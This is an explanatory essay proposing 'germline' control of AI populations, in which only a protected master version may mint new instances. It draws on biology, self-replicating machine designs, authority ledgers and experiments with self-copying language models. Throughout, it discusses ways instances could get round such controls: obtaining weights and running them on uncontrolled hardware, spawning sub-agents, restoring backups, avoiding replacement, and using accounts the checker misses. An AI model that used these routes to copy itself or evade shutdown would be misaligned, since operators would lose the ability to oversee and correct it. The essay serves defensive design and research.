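# Restricting AI copying to protected master versions: a germline design for AI populations

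## What the scheme is and the biology it borrows from

In a germline design for a large population of AI systems, every new system is copied from a single protected original, and no working system can make another. The design is meant to keep goals steady over many rounds of copying. If a working system changes because of what it reads or remembers, or because someone tampers with it, the change should not reach later systems. The name comes from biology. Many animals, including humans, pass on genes only through the germline, the cells that become eggs and sperm, so a mutation in a skin or nerve cell never reaches the next generation.

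Suppose an operator runs a million AI instances, some writing software and others scheduling ships into a harbour. No instance can start another. When the operator wants more instances, an authorised process reads a single guarded file, checks that nobody has altered it, and starts new copies from it. When an instance finishes its job or goes wrong, the operator shuts it down, and whatever it picked up while running is lost.

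The file holds the model's weights, which are billions or more of numbers that training adjusts until the model behaves roughly as its makers want. Ordinary use reads the weights without changing them. An instance is a running copy of the model, consisting of one or more computers that have loaded the weights and are using them to turn input into output. Its context is the input it is working from at a given moment, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and the documents it has opened. Many instances also have a memory, usually notes that they save outside the weights and load into the context later. A million instances can therefore run on identical weights and still behave differently, because their contexts and memories differ.

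The master version is the guarded file. Minting means making an instance from it through the authorised process. Copy authority is the permission and practical ability to start new instances. In a germline design, no working instance has copy authority.

### The condition the scheme removes

The worry behind all this is natural selection, which needs less to get going than people tend to assume. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

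- Individuals in a population differ (variation).
- The differences affect how well they survive and how much they reproduce (differential fitness).
- Parents and offspring resemble each other in fitness (heredity).

A population evolves as long as all three conditions hold. They don't require genes, and Lewontin noted that offspring could just as well resemble their parents because of culture. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. Spare computing capacity would therefore not protect a population of AIs from selection.

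*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that AI agents meet the three conditions. They differ in algorithms, data and computing resources. They can build on earlier versions, learn from one another and transfer what they store. Those that are more accurate, cheaper or more self-preserving are more likely to displace the rest. This could go wrong without anyone intending it. Suppose an instance's notes come to include a habit of starting helpers whenever a task looks long. If it can make those helpers by copying itself, notes included, they will have the habit too and start helpers of their own. Instances without the habit make fewer copies, so after enough rounds most of the population has it.

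The scheme targets heredity. Instances still differ from one another, and some still last longer because operators keep the useful ones running. But no instance leaves descendants, however long it runs, and each new instance comes from the master and inherits nothing from earlier instances. In a 1985 restatement, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin called all three conditions necessary as well as sufficient. Removing one should then be enough to prevent evolution by natural selection, though how close to zero inheritance has to fall must be calculated. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) mention three ways regulators might respond to evolving AI: control replication, control heredity, or reshape selection. A germline design controls replication in order to control heredity.

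Computers can copy files exactly. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that replicates by copying its weight file produces no variation, so it replicates without evolving. But an exact copy includes any changes made to the original. An instance that has been trained further, or that carries a year of notes, would pass all of it on. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) lists the inheritance of improvements that earlier models or agents learned as the AI counterpart of Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit traits that a parent acquired during its life. Animals mostly can't do this, but AI systems can unless someone builds a barrier.

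### Weismann's barrier

The German biologist August Weismann proposed the barrier in animals. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's entry *The Germ-Plasm*, he argued in an 1885 essay that offspring inherit only the hereditary substance of the germ cells. He developed this into a theory of heredity in his book *The Germ-Plasm* (1893 in English). Information passes from the germline to the body, because every body cell descends from a fertilised egg, but it does not pass back. If sunlight causes a mutation in a skin cell, for example, the person's children do not inherit it.

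Richard Dawkins later drew a similar distinction among replicators, a term for anything that leaves copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* defines a "germ-line" replicator as one that is potentially the ancestor of an indefinitely long line of copies, and a "dead-end" replicator as one that is not. The master version is a germ-line replicator. A working instance is more of a dead end than a skin cell, since skin cells divide. It is closer to a mature human red blood cell, which has no nucleus and cannot divide.

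Bodies also protect the DNA in their germline much better than the DNA in their other cells. Milholland, Dong and colleagues (2017) made the first direct comparison of the two mutation rates in *Differences between germline and somatic mutation rates in humans and mice*. For the germline, they counted new mutations found in children but in neither parent. For somatic (body) cells, they sequenced individual skin cells, the human ones from a six-year-old boy, and counted the differences between each cell's DNA and the donor's usual sequence. They then divided the counts by the estimated number of cell divisions that had led to each cell.

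| Mutations per base pair per cell division | Germline | Skin cells | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.66 × 10⁻⁹ | about 80 |
| Mouse | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ | about 68 |

The division counts are rough, but the gap doesn't depend much on them. Milholland and colleagues calculated that the boy's skin cells would need to have divided more than 8,000 extra times for the two human rates to be equal, which is impossible. However, the comparison covers only one type of body cell.

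A human body has some 37 trillion cells and reserves its best maintenance for the few whose errors would last. An operator with a million AI instances is in a similar position, because thoroughly checking one master file takes far less work than checking every running instance, each with its own memory. A germline design lets the operator tolerate a fair number of errors in the instances so long as none of them get into the master file.

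Even in animals, some information crosses the barrier into the germ cells. The John Templeton Foundation's *Worms that can change their evolutionary fate* describes an example in the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Signals from the worm's neurons raise or lower the levels of small RNA molecules, which enter the germ cells and change how genes there behave, and its offspring inherit the change. An AI operator would probably want a controlled transfer of this kind, because otherwise nothing that a million instances learn on the job would improve the next generation.

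### Buss and the competition between cells

Biologists disagree about why animals set a germline aside. The best-known explanation, and the one most relevant to AI, comes from Leo Buss's 1987 book *The Evolution of Individuality*. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) lays out the reasoning. A body starts as a single cell, so at first all its cells carry the same genes and have no evolutionary reason to compete. As copying errors build up, a mutation eventually makes one lineage of cells divide faster, or makes it more likely to end up as eggs or sperm, at the body's expense. Selection among cells favours that lineage, but selection among organisms works against it.

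Early separation of the germline shortens the time in which such a mutant can enter it. *C. elegans* sets its germline aside after only four cell divisions. A mutant that arises in the soma after that dies with the body, however well it competes. Buss proposed that competition between cells caused early separation to evolve. If a mutation that made the germline split off sooner arose before the split, the offspring would carry it in every cell, so it could spread as long as it did no serious harm.

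Cancer is an example of this, and it also shows the limit of what the barrier does. Lewontin had already described tumours as natural selection among cells. But Howe and colleagues point out that this selection is brief, because a tumour can adapt only a little before the host dies and the adaptations are lost. The germline barrier keeps the tumour's mutations out of the patient's children, but it doesn't protect the patient. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams are exceptions, because they pass from one animal to another and have continued to evolve. The dog cancers show adaptations for avoiding the host's defences. These are body cells that have in effect become their own germline. The AI equivalent would be an instance that obtains a copy of its weights and runs them on hardware the operator doesn't control. The state of the official master version would then have no effect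 on what that instance's descendants become.

Buss's account has problems as an explanation of how the germline evolved. The first animals probably had few cells, as Howe and colleagues note, so mutants had little opportunity to arise before reproduction, and a strict germline may not have been needed. Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues (2016), in *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline*, offer a rival explanation, in which separating the germline early protects the quality of mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy and carry a few genes of their own. On either account, a working barrier prevents mutations in body cells from being passed to offspring, and this effect matters more for the AI design than the germline's origin.

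### Plants do without it

Plants are hard to reconcile with the biological argument that a large cooperative population needs a germline. An oak makes its pollen and acorns from the same growing tips that make its wood and leaves, so a mutation in a branch can end up in the seeds. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, collected data on 138 species across the multicellular groups. Every plant, fungus, red alga and brown alga for which they had germline data forms its germ cells late. They found early separation of germ cells from body cells in only five groups: vertebrates and their close relatives, molluscs, segmented worms, the large group that includes insects and nematodes, and one lineage of green algae.

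Species that separate their germline early had more cell types for their size, but the association disappeared when Howe and colleagues left animals out of the data. The green algae that separate their germline early never became especially complex. With so few independent cases, some other animal trait could explain the association. Even if early separation is the cause, it might help by making development more flexible rather than by suppressing conflict.

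One suggestion for how plants manage without the barrier is that their rigid cell walls hold cells in place, so a rogue lineage can't spread through the organism as a tumour can. Another is that each branch grows from a very small group of cells, so a bad mutation tends to fill a whole branch, and the branches then compete. Without the barrier, though, plants have a higher mutation rate per generation. Some animals also get by without it. For decades, laboratories have kept strains of a flatworm that reproduce only by splitting in two, with no visible loss of function.

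So the barrier is one solution among several, and an AI population might also be kept in order by other means, such as tightly confining each instance. It is unclear how well this plant solution would carry over to AI, because instances that exchange messages and files over a network look more like animal cells, which move about, than like walled plant cells.

### Where the analogy stops

The bigger difficulty is that animals with strict germlines still evolve, as vertebrates did from fish to humans. The barrier keeps changes the body accumulates during life from being inherited, but it doesn't prevent errors in the germline itself. Lindsay, Rahbari and colleagues (2019), in *Similarities and differences in patterns of germline mutation between mice and humans*, estimated the human rate at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per base pair per generation, and Milholland and colleagues found the same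 rate. A person has roughly six billion base pairs, counting both sets of chromosomes, so each child starts life with around 70 new mutations, and more if the parents are older. Selection then acts on these mutations.

Unlike any biological germline, the master version is supposed to stay identical bit for bit unless someone decides to change it. Exact digital copying makes it feasible to prevent accidental changes. Deliberate changes depend on the judgment of whoever makes them, and a bad change to the master reaches every instance copied from it afterwards. Lewontin's principles of evolution by selection also apply to whole populations as well as to individuals, so if several developers each keep a master version and customers choose among them, the master versions themselves may start to evolve.

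Another difference is that an AI instance that had acquired the goal of copying itself could look for clever ways around the barrier, whereas Howe and colleagues remark that there is "no cleverness in the way cancers arise and evolve". The barrier for AI consists of permissions, keys and locked hardware, and people make mistakes with all of these.

### The parts and where they come from

The central part of the scheme, taking reproduction away from the working systems, has been proposed at least twice. *Robot Evolution* (2021) suggested that robots able to evolve should reproduce only in a reproduction centre, where people could count them, cap the number built per day, test each new one before release, and stop the process with a kill switch. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry reached a similar conclusion about AI in 2026. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research,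 their main recommendation is that humans keep complete, central control over the reproduction of AI systems. In a published commentary, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled AI evolution would be a grave threat but thought the three researchers had overstated how close it is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm.

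The other parts of the scheme come from elsewhere. Signed files, and hardware that checks them before running anything, come from computer security. Carl Shulman has proposed returning AI systems to a saved state, and the scheme does this regularly for each instance. Voting among redundant copies is an old technique in fault-tolerant engineering, and machine learning has methods for merging what separate copies have learned. The scheme adds local master versions for populations so far apart that signals between them take years. Writers on AI lock-in, the possibility that some feature of the future becomes nearly impossible to change, have argued that error correction and redundancy could keep an AI's goals stable for trillions of years. No single author seems to have combined all of these ideas.

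## Separating permission to work from permission to copy

A working instance needs many permissions. A coding agent, for example, may have to read and edit files, run programs, call outside services and spend money on computing. A germline design can leave all of these in place and remove only copy authority. This requires the operator to know which instances have copy authority, which is hard to tell because several permissions that look harmless separately can together provide it.

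An instance has copy authority if it can cause another AI system to start running, on any weights, without approval from a person or process outside its control. An instance that can request a new instance, but is sometimes refused, only has permission to ask. If every request succeeds automatically, the instance has copy authority up to whatever cap applies. Copy authority depends on what the instance can do, whatever its instructions are, so an instance ordered never to copy itself still has it if it can read its weights file and has the password to a cloud account.

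Four other permissions are easy to confuse with it:

- Permission to run lets an instance use computers for its own work. The operator can stop it and resume it on another machine, and there is still only one instance.
- Permission to modify lets an instance change its notes, its code or even its weights. This adds no instance by itself. But an instance that can rewrite its own code and restart has chosen what runs next, so the restart counts as starting a new system.
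- Permission to delegate lets an instance hand a task to another agent, which may have been running for months. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a kind of contract that fixes who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purposes.
- Permission to read the weights lets an instance open the file that defines it. With a spare computer, that is most of what copying takes. However, an instance can also start copies without ever seeing the weights, by calling a service that starts them.

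Software can keep these permissions separate. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) presents a formal model for networks of AI agents that lists starting a new agent, stopping one, delegating to one and reading memory as separate capabilities. Similarly, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can deny Claude the tool that starts helper agents without denying it the others, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*.

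### Hard cases

The most common hard case is an agent that starts sub-agents. Coding agents routinely start several helpers, give each a part of the task and collect the results. Each helper is a new running instance, even if its job differs from its parent's. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, also counts both exact copies and sub-agents with a different function as replication. Under the proposal, rules fixed in advance would state whether an agent may replicate, how many agents it may create, to what depth, and on which models and machines. The rules would be fixed in advance because agents replicate too fast for anyone to decide each case as it comes up. Such a rule can count as outside approval, provided the agent can't change it.

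Existing tools already have some of these limits, but the settings vary a lot. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, gives a default cap of six open agent threads, and by default helpers cannot start their own helpers. The defaults in OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* are looser: each agent can have five active helpers, and the chain can go five levels deep. If every agent used its full allowance, one main agent would have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 descendants. For a germline design, the depth limit probably matters more than the cap on the number of agents, because a habit of starting more helpers can build up over generations only if helpers can start their own.

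Neither limit restricts what each helper can do. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) scored the participants in three coding agents on 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder. A participant gets 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. Its overall score is the average. In the Codex mode that asks the user to approve riskier actions, the main agent could bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user, which gives (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764. The helpers it started also scored 0.764. In OpenCode, even a helper meant only for exploring code matched the main agent's 0.896. Google's Gemini CLI restricts some helpers much more, and one scored at most 0.115. Starting a helper can therefore give it all of the parent's authority without reducing the parent's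 own.

An instance might also train a smaller model on its own outputs. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica, with its weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. The smaller model doesn't fit this definition because it has new weights, but it learns to imitate the instance's outputs and may pick up whatever habits show in them. The definition of copy authority therefore has to cover any weights, not only the instance's own. Training only produces a file, and an operator may well want instances to train small models as part of their work. An instance has copy authority if it can also start the new model running without approval.

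Writing notes for a successor doesn't start a new instance, so it requires no copy authority, but the notes can still pass on changes. Cai and colleagues distinguish new agents that inherit all of their parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none, and describe note files that agents keep between sessions. Memory needs its own rules because an operator could ban copying completely and still have a population in which each instance reads the last one's notes and inherits its habits.

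Whether restoring a backup counts as copying depends partly on whether the original is still running. If it is, restoring the backup makes a second instance. If it has stopped, the number of instances stays the same, but the restored one keeps everything the original had picked up before the save, so it doesn't come from the master version. A germline design should treat both cases as the creation of a new instance. An instance that can restore its own backups has copy authority, because it could save itself once and restore that save a thousand times.

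### Replicators that carry no plan of themselves

Designers of hypothetical nanoscale machines wanted the machines to multiply without getting out of control, so their designs kept the construction plan outside the machines.

The starting point was the mathematician John von Neumann's design for a machine that builds copies of itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe its four parts:

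- a constructor, which builds any machine whose blueprint it receives;
- a copier, which duplicates blueprints;
- a controller, which switches the other two on in turn;
- a blueprint of the constructor, copier and controller.

The controller first switches on the copier, which duplicates the blueprint. It then switches on the constructor, which follows the blueprint to build a new constructor, copier and controller, and joins them to the duplicate. The machine uses the blueprint both as something to copy and as instructions. Without the separate copying step, the blueprint would also have to describe itself, so it would need to contain another blueprint, and so on without end. Biologists later found the same double use in living cells, where enzymes copy the DNA and structures called ribosomes build proteins from its instructions.

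A machine that passes on its own blueprint can evolve, because a part added to the blueprint will appear in the next machine and its descendants. Von Neumann wanted this because he was interested in how machines could become more complex over generations. Freitas and Merkle instead argued that a simpler machine should be able to replicate without being able to evolve.

In the broadcast architecture, the constructors have no blueprint and no general-purpose computer. One central computer holds the plans and broadcasts instructions, and the constructors carry out each step as it arrives. Freitas and Merkle recount that in 1992 Merkle called such constructors "gutless wonders" because they could barely follow an instruction like moving an arm one nanometre to the left. After enough steps, a constructor has built a second one, which takes instructions from the same broadcast. Similarly, a cell's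 nucleus sends chemical instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes.

Freitas and Merkle list three advantages of the broadcast architecture. The part that replicates is smaller and simpler, the operator can quickly switch it to building something new, and it is "inherently safe" because a constructor can't function on its own, so replication stops if the broadcast stops. The Foresight Guidelines, safety recommendations for nanotechnology that Freitas and Merkle helped draft, suggest dependence on broadcasts as one safety mechanism and recommend that replicating systems leave audit trails. These arguments concern proposed machines, so they show at most that the separation is coherent.

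Software can borrow the idea that something can multiply without holding its own plan, which lets whoever holds the plan stop it. The safety argument carries over less well. A gutless wonder is safe because it can do almost nothing alone, but operators want AI instances to do a lot of work independently. The computers that run an instance also need its weights, so the plan is already on the machine. Ordinary file commands can act as von Neumann's copier, and any suitable computer can act as his constructor. A germline design has to prevent the instance's actions from reaching any of these.

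Hosted AI services come closer to the broadcast architecture. In the hosted sessions that OpenAI's *Agents API* describes, OpenAI runs the agent and provides the sandbox it works in, while the customer's application sends input and receives events. A person who copied everything on the customer's computer would still have no weights, and would depend on OpenAI for every step. The sandbox where the agent acts doesn't need the weights either, because the model runs on other machines. An agent confined to such a sandbox is a bit like a broadcast constructor with a very capable central computer. The problem is that this central computer runs the AI itself, whereas in the nanotechnology designs it was a conventional machine under human control.

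### Dividing authority between copies

Another way to limit the harm from copying is to ensure that it creates no new authority to act. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, take this approach for agents that rewrite their own code, fork into several versions and sometimes return to earlier ones. They call each authorised version a generation, even when its code is identical to that of an earlier one.

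The main example is an agent that can pay out a total of 100 units and occupy one slot for running jobs. It produces two modified versions of itself, each harmless when reviewed separately. If the reviewer gives each one the parent's grant, the pair can spend 200 units and occupy two slots, which nobody approved. After ten rounds of doubling, 1,024 agents could spend 102,400 units. Different permissions can also become harmful in combination. If one version keeps the ability to read sensitive data and the other keeps the ability to send data outside, together they may be able to leak the data, even though neither grant alone allowed it.

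The total goes wrong because it depends on the number of copies, and the agents decide that number. So forking has to divide authority. In Zhu and Wang's scheme, a ledger outside the agents' control records each generation's parent, grant and spending, and a checker consults the ledger before it lets any protected action through. If the parent has spent 25 of its 100 units, its children's budgets can add up to at most 75, and the parent loses its authority at the moment the children gain theirs. For all the generations that descend from one original grant, the rule is:

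total already spent + total budget left to active generations ≤ original grant

A fork can redistribute or reduce the second amount but can't increase it. A payment moves units from the second amount to the first. So no sequence of forks and payments can push the sum of the two above the original grant. Some permissions, such as permission to carry out a particular kind of action, don't divide into units. In the version that Zhu and Wang built, only one active generation can hold each of these.

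Today's tools mix two approaches, copying authority to helpers and having them share a single budget. In Anthropic's Claude Code, built-in helpers inherit the main conversation's permission rules, but their requests count toward the same usage limits.

Replacing one version with another needs similar care. If the operator switches on the new version first and the system crashes before the old one is retired, both can spend. If the operator retires the old version first, a crash could leave no version working. Zhu and Wang's ledger makes both changes in a single transaction, so every new protected action comes either before the switch, when only the old version has authority, or after it, when only the new one does. While a replacement is pending, the old version can't make new payments, because it could otherwise spend the money that the new version is about to receive.

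Rolling an agent back to old code could also restore its old authority. If the ledger identified an agent only by its code, an agent that had used 90 of its 100 units could return to yesterday's version and claim the full 100 again. The ledger therefore gives every generation a new number and counts a restored version as a new generation, even though its code is old. The restored version needs new approval, and its budget is at most the remaining 10 units.

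The ledger stores with each generation an identifier for itself and each of its ancestors, so that revocation can reach descendants. When the operator revokes an ancestor, its identifier goes on a permanent list, and the checker refuses new protected actions by any generation whose record contains an identifier from that list. Nobody has to find the descendants, because the checker will refuse even a great-grandchild that was offline at the time when it next tries to act. This requires the checker to have the current list, which is difficult to ensure over very long distances. Ordinary retirement doesn't have this effect, so children keep working after a fork retires their parent. The code of a revoked lineage can return only under a new grant from an independent authority, and only when no generation in that population is still active.

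The scheme also stops a new version from approving itself. Approval has to come from a source that the version's proposer doesn't control, and several approvers under one controller don't count as independent.

### What the tests and proofs cover

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 32 cases, of which it should allow 14 and refuse 18. They ran each case through two different ways of sending commands, and all 64 decisions were correct. They also scored some simpler rules on the same 32 cases:

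| Rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Keep trusting any session that is still live | 14 |
| Require code and settings identical to the approved version | 18 |
| Cancel authority along revoked lines of delegation | 23 |
| Check each new version separately against its parent's limits | 29 |
| Full scheme | 32 |

The rule that scored 29 did nearly as well as the full scheme, but one of its three mistakes was the failure in the main example, where two siblings each receive the parent's budget. Requiring identical code blocked every violation but also every harmless update.

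In another test, Zhu and Wang killed the program at 16 different points during a replacement. It recovered to the complete state before the switch 12 times and to the complete state after it 4 times, and it never left both versions active or both inactive. A separately written program then checked the records of the 64 runs. It accepted all 64 and rejected all 28 records that the researchers had falsified.

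These results show that the program follows its own rules, but not how well the scheme would work in a real deployment, because Zhu and Wang chose the cases and built simplified versions of the competing rules themselves. They also connected the ledger to two public systems for self-modifying agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine, but each test involved a single descendant. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, they made one prepared edit and did not run the full open-ended evolution process.

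The proofs cover any sequence of forks, replacements, rollbacks and revocations, provided that ten assumptions hold. Most of these are about the ledger. For example, the proofs assume that nobody can rewrite its history, that it records every generation's parent, and that each transaction happens completely or not at all. They also assume that approvals come from whoever they appear to come from. The prototype doesn't check digital signatures, so a real system would need cryptography to verify who gave each approval.

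The proofs also don't cover goals; Zhu and Wang treat alignment as a separate property. A generation could rewrite itself, pass review with a subtly changed goal and hand it to the next generation without exceeding its budget. Their scheme limits how much a drifting lineage can do, whereas a germline design tries to prevent such a lineage from forming. An operator could combine the two by requiring every replacement to come from the master version.

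The most important assumption is complete mediation, meaning that every protected action passes through the checker. If an agent can make payments from an account that somebody forgot to connect to it, the proofs don't apply to those payments. For a germline design, starting an AI system would have to be a protected action. The operator would then need to close every other route to a computer that could run the model, including cloud accounts, stolen passwords and rented hardware. This requires much more than controlling a company's payments, since most of those computers belong to someone else.

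An escaped copy would have no active record in the ledger, so it couldn't spend the operator's budget through the checker. It could still do anything that doesn't require the checker's approval, including making more copies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown at the edge of what the deploying organisation's governance can address. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that whoever is legally responsible for an agent should be liable for its unregistered copies, and that registered agents should be required to report any unregistered agent they encounter. Both measures might discourage escapes or help find the copies, but neither would stop an agent that already had the weights and a computer to run them on.

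## Whether central copying stops natural selection among AI instances

The case for central copying is a short argument:

1. A trait can build up by natural selection only if new instances inherit it from earlier ones.
2. In a germline design, new instances inherit only from the master version.
3. So traits that working instances pick up on the job cannot build up from one generation to the next.

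Lewontin's conditions support the claim that selection needs inheritance. The claim that instances inherit only from the master is easier to dispute, because a new instance starts work with much more than its weights.

### One habit under two copying rules

Suppose 10 of an operator's 100 instances pick up a habit that doubles their copying. Each round, an ordinary instance makes one copy of itself, an instance with the habit makes two, and then the old instances shut down. The 10 leave 20 copies and the other 90 leave 90, so the habit's share rises from 10% to 20/110, or 18%. After the next round it is 40/130, or 31%. More than half the instances have the habit after the fourth round, and 99% have it after the tenth.

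Suppose instead that the same instances can only request new instances, which the operator copies from the master. Instances with the habit still make twice as many requests, and the next cohort still has 110 members, but none of them starts with the habit. If one in ten picks it up on the job each round, the share with the habit will be 10% at the end of every round.

Self-copying instances could also improve the habit. An instance that already makes two copies might find a way to make three, and its descendants would inherit that method. Each minted instance has to rediscover every step within a single working life. This limit probably matters more than the percentages, because it rules out most adaptations that take a long series of small improvements among minted instances.

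The example assumes that old instances shut down, but a trait can also become common because the instances that have it keep running. Suppose the operator fills 100 slots and replaces the occupants every month, and each month 1% of the ordinary instances learn to avoid replacement. These instances would hold about 11 slots after a year and about 45 after five years, although no instance has copied itself. Minting doesn't prevent this, but a limit on how long any instance may run would, provided the operator can enforce it on instances that have learned to avoid replacement.

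### Experiments with self-copying language models

In November 2026, Hintze reported experiments on whether language models can reproduce and evolve. The experiments cover three of the five ways of reproducing in this table: writing a program, copying weights with random changes, and teaching. Teaching involves fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, usually on a small set of texts.

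| How the model reproduces | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its weight file | The exact weights | None | Replicates but cannot evolve (earlier work by others) |
| Writes a program that trains a new model | The program's text | Errors in writing the text | Replicates, and selection improves it |
| Copies its weights with random changes | The changed weights | The random changes | Dies out, freezes, or improves a little and stalls |
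| Teaches a new model from its own outputs | The program's text and some knowledge | Errors in writing the text | Passes on the text almost exactly, the knowledge only in part |
| Copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | Untested |

A germline design uses the first method, exact copying of the weight file, but the operator does the copying and always copies from the master.

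Unlike exact copying, reproduction by writing a program allows evolution. Hintze's first model of this kind had about 1.2 million parameters and had memorised a 1,791-byte program. The model writes out the program, and a test environment runs it to train a new model, which writes out the same program and repeats the cycle. Writing errors act as mutations. At first, every error broke the program, so Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores. In one offspring, "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of that model's offspring had the same misspelling.

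Selection then improved copying accuracy. Hintze started a population of 100 smaller models, with about 27,000 parameters each, from a text that produced exact copies only 5.5% of the time. Models that copied more accurately or needed fewer resources to train left more working offspring. After 16 generations, copies were exact 92% of the time.

Content that did not affect reproduction decayed. One lineage carried 100 questions with their answers, such as the capital of France, and could answer all of them at the start. After 300 steps, mutations had altered 26 of the lines and the model answered 84 correctly. The goals of a self-copying AI would be subject to the same decay if they did not affect how many copies it left.

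In the experiment closest to the worry about natural selection among AI instances, Hintze used a model's weights as the inherited material. The model had only 10,761 weights. It wrote out a program that copied the model's weight file and sometimes changed weights at random. The model's output also included a controller for a simple game in which an agent must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The original controller handled 40 of the 80 test cases correctly, and models with better scores had more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, a copy had about one changed weight on average. At the lowest, only about one copy in thirty had any.

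Surviving models improved from 50% to an average of between 57% and 60%, depending on the mutation rate, and then stalled. At the highest rate, most populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection removed them. Twelve populations at that rate survived by switching off their own mutation. Nearly every working model in them wrote "#0" partway through the line of code that changes the weights. The "#" turns the rest of the line into a comment, so the computer skipped the instruction and the offspring were exact copies. These models outcompeted the others because none of their offspring carried a fatal mutation. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which exact copies could not reproduce, and all 80 died out.

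The frozen populations ended up copying their weights exactly, as a germline design requires. But each population preserved the weights it had when it froze, including all the mutations accumulated by then, whereas minting preserves weights that somebody has checked.

These results transfer only partly to large models. The smallest model that wrote a working self-replicating program for Hintze had 27 billion parameters, about 2.5 million times as many as the model in the weights experiment. The tiny model's weights did little besides store one 2,030-byte text, 1,430 bytes of which were code, so a mutation with any effect usually damaged the copying. A large model with access to its own files could copy them with an ordinary command. Small changes to its weights would probably leave that ability intact, so it might not melt down in the same way.

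Large models also tend to change through purposeful fine-tuning and notes rather than random noise. Hintze did not test copying plus fine-tuning, and describes it as the route that remains open to large models. Exact copies don't vary, however big the model is, so that point does carry over. The pressure towards accurate copying may carry over too, but it is a poor safeguard because it would preserve a bad goal as faithfully as a good one.

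Teaching currently takes too much computing time, at least for amateurs. Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, a real model with 0.6 billion parameters, as the parent. After about two days on a rented data-centre chip, the child had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over random guessing on standard benchmarks. Hintze estimated that teaching 100 better children, each with about two thirds of the parent's knowledge, would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. A large AI company has far more hardware, so these times are a weaker guide to what a company could do.

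### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a PNAS paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (April 2026), distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The distinction appears in the abstract, which The Living Library reprints.

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes the paper's examples of both breeding and ecosystem evolution. Developers already breed prompts, the instructions that steer a model, by generating many variants and keeping those that score best. The standard ecosystem example is Tierra, a simulation from more than 30 years ago in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, with no goal set for them. Parasites evolved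 that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and used their neighbours' code. Their hosts evolved resistance, then parasites of the parasites appeared. The paper describes breeding as less likely to end in catastrophe, but doesn't describe it as safe.

AI breeders select for intelligence, whereas farmers bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, neither of which helps an animal escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release on the paper, says that selecting for intelligence will make AI better at deceiving people and escaping control. It also says that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that defeat it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The three researchers therefore want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

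Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics because those that barely survive a dose go on to breed, and their descendants improve on the resistance they inherit. Under a germline design, an instance copied from a protected master has no descendants if it almost escapes, so later instances start no closer to escaping. But an instance that gets out completely, with its weights and a computer to run them on, starts a lineage, and every later attempt to delete its copies favours the ones that are hardest to find. The control can therefore tolerate near misses, as long as they leave nothing behind for other instances to read, but not a single full escape.

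Ordinary training might also teach an instance how to escape, without any evolution. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but they worry that the abilities could move AI from the breeder scenario into the ecosystem one.

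The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this transition is much further away. His essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which PNAS published in condensed form as a commentary in July 2026, compares today's AI to domesticated animals. Selection by humans meets Lewontin's conditions, but it need not produce selfish creatures, because companies, regulators and customers mostly reward obedient, helpful systems.

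Much of the dispute concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the PNAS paper presents as a step towards an ecosystem. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks some as parents, has them modify their own code, and adds the offspring that still run and can still edit code. Boudry points out that humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. No agent reproduces on its own outside the experiment. He seems right about this, and it matters for a germline design, which tries to keep every decision to copy under human control.

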